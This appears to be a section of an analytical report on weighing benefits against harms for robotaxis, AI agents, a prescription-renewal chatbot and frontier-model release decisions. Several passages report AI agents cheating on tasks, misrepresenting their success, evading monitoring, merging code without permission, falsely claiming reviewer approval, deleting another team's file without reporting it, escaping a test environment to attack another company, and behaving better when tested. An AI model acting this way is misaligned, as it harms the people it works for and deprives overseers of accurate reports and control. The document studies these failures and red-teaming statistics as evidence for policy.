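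Cruise's case looks more like a backlash. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her too and stopped, then dragged her as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about them. Cruise halted driverless operation nationwide two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company later admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation.

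General Motors kept Cruise going for another year, and some of its cars returned to the road with safety drivers. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expanding and growing competition. The crash and the concealment had put Cruise more than a year behind Waymo, so they probably contributed to that decision. But cost can end a programme without any scandal, as it did when Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI in 2022.

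In March 2024, despite what Cruise had done, California allowed Waymo to expand in Los Angeles and south of San Francisco, and by August Waymo was giving 100,000 paid rides a week. Losing Cruise, one of the two leading companies, probably meant fewer robotaxis for a while, but nothing like the general ban in Kalra's scenario followed.

The self-driving industry survived the Uber and Cruise crashes, but two cases can't rule out a backlash that ends it. If each crash had had a 50% chance of ending the industry, it would still have had a 25% chance of surviving both. Neither crash was the hardest test of public reaction, either, because people could partly blame a human in both. Uber's car had a safety driver, and a human driver hit the pedestrian first in the Cruise crash. Nobody knows how the public would react if an empty robotaxi ran over a child and was plainly at fault.

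A regulator should therefore give some weight to the risk of a backlash, but less than the industry's supporters often do. If predicting panic were enough to stop a fleet, opponents would have good reason to predict it. Cruise's case also suggests requiring companies to hand over the complete video of any serious crash within a day or so, which would cost little.

### Should residents get a vote?

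In California, state agencies decide where robotaxis may operate. In August 2023 the state's utilities regulator voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides across San Francisco at all hours, despite objections from city officials. In October 2025 a Waymo ran over KitKat, a corner-shop cat well known in the city's Mission District. Jackie Fielder, who represents the area on the city's board of supervisors, responded with a resolution asking the state to let each county's voters decide whether to allow driverless cars.

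Crash statistics don't include cats, and KitKat would count for very little in a ledger of benefits and harms. But the proposal was about who decides, and the residents have a reasonable case on that question. They live with the blocked streets and the risk, while the state agencies that decide answer to voters who mostly live elsewhere.

A vote wouldn't provide the kind of consent a surgeon needs from a patient, because if 51% vote yes, the other 49% still have to share the streets with the cars. A no vote would deprive people who can't drive of trips that might matter a great deal to them, and some people would die in crashes that the cars would have prevented. County votes could also force robotaxis to turn back at some county lines.

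When a vote is held may matter as much as who gets to vote. Stockholm ran a congestion charge for seven months in 2006 and then held a referendum on it. Only about a third of residents had supported the charge before the trial, but a majority voted to keep it. Everyone in the city had lived with the charge, so the change can't be explained by enthusiasts trying it first, as it can be with robotaxi riders. A vote on robotaxis before any arrive would mostly measure how people imagine them.

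It would make sense for the state to keep deciding whether a car is safe enough, since a county can't easily test software, and for residents to have more say over how many cars come, where they stop and which streets they avoid. If there is a yes-or-no vote, the city could hold it after a year's trial with a small fleet and print the number of injuries and blocked streets on the ballot next to the figures for human drivers.

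## How are benefits and failures weighed for AI agents and frontier models?

A city can compare driverless taxis with human drivers by injuries per mile. AI agents have no such unit, since an agent might tidy a spreadsheet in one task and rewrite a company's payment system in the next. Its failure rate therefore depends heavily on which tasks people count. The same is true of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which power many of these agents.

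The basic rule still applies, with a programmer or a doctor as the comparison instead of a driver. But one model may serve millions of people, so rare failures add up. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests and handles 100 million requests a day, it gives 10,000 dangerous answers a day.

Deliberate misuse is a bigger difference from driving. Snow doesn't adapt to a taxi's weaknesses, but someone who wants help with a weapon can keep rewording the request until a model complies. In November 2026 the security startup Gray Swan ran a public contest in which 4,508 people tried to break the safeguards of 26 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows that only 2.8% of their attempts worked, but 26% of the participants succeeded at least once. The 26% figure is more relevant for a determined attacker.

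### Counting code or counting releases

Counting what an agent produces can easily overstate its benefits. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study compared developers who had adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

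| What the researchers counted | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A 180% increase in commits led to only a 30% increase in releases, probably because people still have to review the code and decide what to ship. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human work that follows it, which means that extra code can replace very little of that work. In a single stage where code and review matter equally, doubling the code at that elasticity would raise output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

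Whether a company measures output by commits or releases can change its decision to use agents. Suppose its programmers ship ten releases a year, each worth $50,000, and agents would cost $300,000 a year. The company would expect agents to add $900,000 if it assumed that output rises with commits, but only $150,000, half of what they cost, if it counted releases.

Even the number of releases may overstate the benefit. The researchers also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. However, the study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, and it can't measure quality directly, so it may miss some of the benefit.

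A company could get more releases by cutting back on review, but reviewers catch the agents' mistakes. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions. In about 2% of them an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% an agent evaded monitoring. Some agents added code to a project's main version without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved it. Less review would increase both the benefits and the expected harm, so a company has to estimate the two together.

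### What a cheating rate leaves out

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, includes a test of reward hacking, which means cheating to get a good score or finish a task. The company runs each model through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which the model cheats. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%.

The gap between those two models is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller gaps could be. Claude Opus 5.5 had a measured rate of 4.1%, for which Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The ranking also depends on the failure mode. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers.

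A cheating rate, like an accident rate, is a weak measure of harm because it counts every case equally. Suppose one agent cheats in 60% of runs, and each case costs $5 to fix. Another cheats in 1% of runs, but each time it deletes data worth $20,000. The expected harm is $3 a run for the first agent and $200 for the second. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. The harm in that case depends on whether the team has a copy.

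Some evidence on the severity of failures comes from real use, but it is weak. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. An AI classifier rated 41% of them as negligible, 38% as minor, 17% as significant and 3% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people probably complain more when the damage is serious. The collection also doesn't show how many tasks went well, so it can't be used to calculate a rate of harm per task.

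*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that a small cheat matters as a warning about what the model would do when more is at stake. The argument has some merit, since a car that passes a stopped school bus may also misread a police officer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers. Seeking the answers to a test is ordinary in reward hacking, but here it led to an attack on another company. A high cheating rate is therefore a good reason to investigate a model, although buyers can't use it to predict how much harm to expect.

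Failures can also change in severity while their rate stays the same. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that more capable models may find more damaging ways to cheat that are also harder to detect. AISI treats its cheating figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

Testing agents one at a time may also miss failures that spread between them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents and found that cheating spreads from one agent to another. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Catching the cheat offered little protection, since 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. A company that runs hundreds of agents together therefore can't estimate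 its total failures by multiplying one agent's failure rate by the number of agents. It would need to test the whole group and keep rejected work out of the record that other agents read.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Before releasing a model, a company usually has people or programs try to make it do harm, a practice called red-teaming. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) derives how many tests without a failure would justify a release.

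Suppose there are only two possibilities. An unsafe model does harm in a share *p* of tests, and an acceptable one does harm half as often. Releasing an unsafe model costs *L* times as much as needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Release is the better choice if its expected cost is no higher than the expected cost of delay:

P(unsafe) × *L* ≤ P(acceptable) × 1

Dividing both sides by *L* × P(acceptable) shows that the odds of the model being unsafe must be no more than 1/*L*. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the odds must be at most 1 to 100, so the company must be about 99% sure that the model is acceptable.

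An unsafe model passes any one test with probability 1 − *p*, and an acceptable one with probability 1 − *p*/2. By Bayes' rule, each clean test multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two:

odds after *n* clean tests = odds before × [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]^*n*

With a harm rate of 1%, that ratio is 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995, so a single clean test hardly changes the odds. Starting from even odds, it takes 915 clean tests in a row to reach 1 to 100. The table shows how many tests other cases need.

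| Harm rate of the unsafe model | *L* = 10 | *L* = 100 | *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 458 | 915 | 1,372 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 | 9,204 | 13,806 |
| 0.01% | 46,049 | 92,097 | 138,145 |

The number of tests required rises by a fixed amount each time an unsafe release becomes ten times as damaging, but it grows tenfold when the harm is ten times as rare. Kalra and Paddock found the same pattern for road deaths. Computer tests are much cheaper than miles driven, but Kaur treats 100,000 tests as a feasible limit, and a harm rate of 0.001% would require more than 900,000.

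This rule accounts for benefits through the harm caused by delay. Holding back a model that would speed up medical research does more harm, so *L* is lower and fewer tests are enough. But a company that earns money from the release has an incentive to choose a low *L*, so it should publish the value it chose before it sees the results.

A company that required a perfect record would hold back nearly every model it was supposed to release, because an acceptable model with a harm rate of 0.5% would get through 915 tests without a failure only about 1% of the time. It would do better to run more tests and allow some failures. Each harmful result doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, so 3,000 tests with no more than 15 failures meet the same standard. An acceptable model would pass under this rule 57% of the time, and an unsafe one would almost never pass.

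The number of tests can also be misleading because many test sets contain rewordings of the same question. If each question has 25 versions and the results within each group are even slightly correlated (0.1), it takes 3.4 tests to provide as much evidence as one independent test, so matching 915 independent tests takes about 3,100. The test questions may also not resemble what people ask in practice. Kaur found that the prompts in two widely used test sets resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled real users' requests.

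Skilled attackers can produce much stronger evidence. Suppose a team's attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. Each failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, so three independent failed campaigns are stronger evidence of safety than 915 clean tests. The 90% figure is hard to establish because the team has to try its methods on a model it knows is dangerous. Even that figure will be too high if the new model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better when it does.

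### Prescriptions without a doctor

Since January 2026, Utah has allowed a chatbot from the startup Doctronic to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines, at $4 per renewal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the chatbot asks about the patient's medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It can then send the renewal to a pharmacy, or pass the patient to a doctor if something needs more attention. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars it from issuing new prescriptions, handling controlled drugs or changing a treatment.

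The chatbot gains independence in steps. For each group of medicines, doctors review the first 250 requests before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The chatbot then works alone and calls a doctor only when its own rules require it. This design is sensible, but the samples are small. Even if doctors found no dangerous errors in all 1,250 requests for a group, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as one in 420, by the method that Kalra and Paddock used.

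The error data so far are thin. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives figures that Doctronic reported to the state and journalists obtained. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the chatbot completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the chatbot over safety concerns. If the chatbot had completed all the reviewed renewals, those 13 are more than 2% of the renewals it completed.

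Doctronic says that its system agreed with doctors 97% of the time and caused no adverse events. The state has only recently begun to check this, using ten volunteer clinicians. Even if Doctronic recorded no adverse events in 600 renewals, the true rate could still be one in 200, and it could be higher if Doctronic did not hear about every patient who became ill. The severity ratings are more reassuring. The law firm Hooper Lundy says the reported incidents ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

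By a rough calculation, one extra serious injury in every 68,000 renewals would cancel out the value of the time the chatbot saves. This assumes that each renewal saves the patient an hour, worth $21.80 at the federal value of time, and that a serious injury counts as 0.105 of a death, or about $1.5 million, as in federal crash analysis. Showing that the injury rate is below this threshold would take about 205,000 renewals without a serious injury, or more than 250 years at the pilot's present pace.

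Saved time is therefore a poor justification for the pilot. A better one is that some people run out of blood-pressure or diabetes medicine because they can't get an appointment. If one renewal in 10,000 prevented a serious injury such as a stroke, that benefit would be worth $149 a renewal, nearly seven times the value of the hour. The chatbot's agreement with doctors doesn't measure this benefit, but the state could measure it by following patients who use the chatbot and similar patients who don't, and comparing their missed medicines and hospital visits.

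The assessment here also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, has said that patients' circumstances have often changed when they return after six months. Some of the medicines also require regular blood tests, and researchers noted in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that public documents don't show whether the chatbot has access to the results. But doctors also renew prescriptions without much information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) therefore considers whether to require access to health records in light of the information usually available for renewals today.

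That is the right comparison for an average error rate, but it doesn't account for faults that affect many patients at once. If the chatbot lacks a rule about a blood test, it will make the same mistake with everyone who takes the medicine. Access to blood-test results would be worth requiring, at least for medicines whose use depends on them.

Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic* reports that the medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused, noting that doctors were still approving every renewal at that stage. In October 2026 it signed agreements with two large hospital systems and other companies to test more AI tools, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Hospitals may be better places to learn how these tools perform, because they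 already hold records that would show what happened to patients.

### Risk limits at AI companies and in the EU

Doctronic's mistakes would mostly harm patients one at a time. For models that might help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, AI companies mostly use limits instead of adding up benefits and harms.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, where severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI may release such a model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model at the "Critical" level could open up new routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind's framework similarly uses critical capability levels and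 a written argument that the company has made the risk manageable.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must define measurable tiers for each major risk, based on what a model can do. It must add a safety margin for uncertainty, and may go ahead only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. But each company sets its own tiers, so two companies could reach different decisions about the same model.

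Companies can't use a model's benefits to offset a catastrophic risk under any of these tests. Meta came closer to weighing the two in its February 2025 framework, where it said that considering benefits was important when deciding how to reduce risks. But it still committed to stop development if a model would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes on its list and the company couldn't reduce the risk.

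These limits resemble the upper limit that Britain's safety regulator sets for industrial risks, above which benefits hardly matter. Such a limit is reasonable for catastrophes, since Jones's and Bostrom's calculations depend on probabilities that nobody can measure. But benefits can still influence the decision informally, because someone has to judge whether safeguards reduce a risk "sufficiently", and that person usually works for the company that wants to release the model. An outside reviewer would make the limit more credible. For everyday failures such as deleted files, comparing benefits and harm works better than a limit, because companies can measure both and repair most of the damage.

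### If rivals would release anyway

A company may argue that releasing a risky model adds little harm because its rivals offer similar ones. This added harm is called the marginal risk. OpenAI's framework allows for this by letting the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. Anthropic used a related argument in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

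The argument is sound when a dangerous capability is already permanently public. Once people have downloaded a model's files, nobody can recall them, so a second model with the same abilities may add very little risk. The argument is much weaker when each company is only predicting what the others will do.

Suppose five companies have equally capable models that could help terrorists kill 10,000 people. The first release would raise the yearly chance of such an attack from zero to 1%, and each later one would add 0.1 percentage points. If every company assumes that the other four will release, each counts only the 0.1 points that its own model adds, or ten expected deaths a year. All five release their models, and the yearly chance rises to 1.4%, or 140 expected deaths. The companies' estimates add up to only 50, so no company counts the other 90. Each can truthfully say that withholding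 its model alone would make little difference, but an agreement among all five to withhold their models would prevent all 140 expected deaths.

The benefits have to be measured against the same comparator as the harms, because a company that counts only its marginal harm but all of its benefits will make almost any release look worthwhile. If customers could get an equally good model from a rival, they would lose little without this one.

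The US Department of Transportation's "no build" baseline offers a partial solution because it excludes improvements that others might make later. By analogy, the baseline for a new AI model would include models that rivals have already released, but not those they only plan to release. Excluding planned models may be too strict if a rival's release is nearly certain. In that case, the company could count the harm from making the capability available earlier. Releasing a model three months before a rival adds three months of risk, though that risk may be small.

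### Six weeks at Anthropic

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, but is continuing smaller-scale research.

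The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. The small effect is plausible because other companies are still training models and Anthropic's research hasn't stopped. The estimate supports the view that one company can't slow the field much by itself.

But two or three days is a poor measure of what the delay is worth, since Anthropic's stated purpose was to make its own model safer. Suppose the next model had a 1% chance of causing a disaster that killed 10 million people, and six weeks of work cut that chance to 0.95%. That would prevent 5,000 expected deaths, even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day. If the work achieved nothing, the delay would have almost no safety benefit. Anthropic could help outsiders judge the benefit by publishing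 what it changed in those weeks and test results from before and after.

Society also loses much less than six weeks of the new model's benefits, because many of Anthropic's customers can use its existing models or a rival's in the meantime, though Anthropic may lose sales. If every leading company waited six weeks, dangerous capabilities might arrive several weeks later instead of two or three days later, but customers would lose more because they would have no newer model to switch to.
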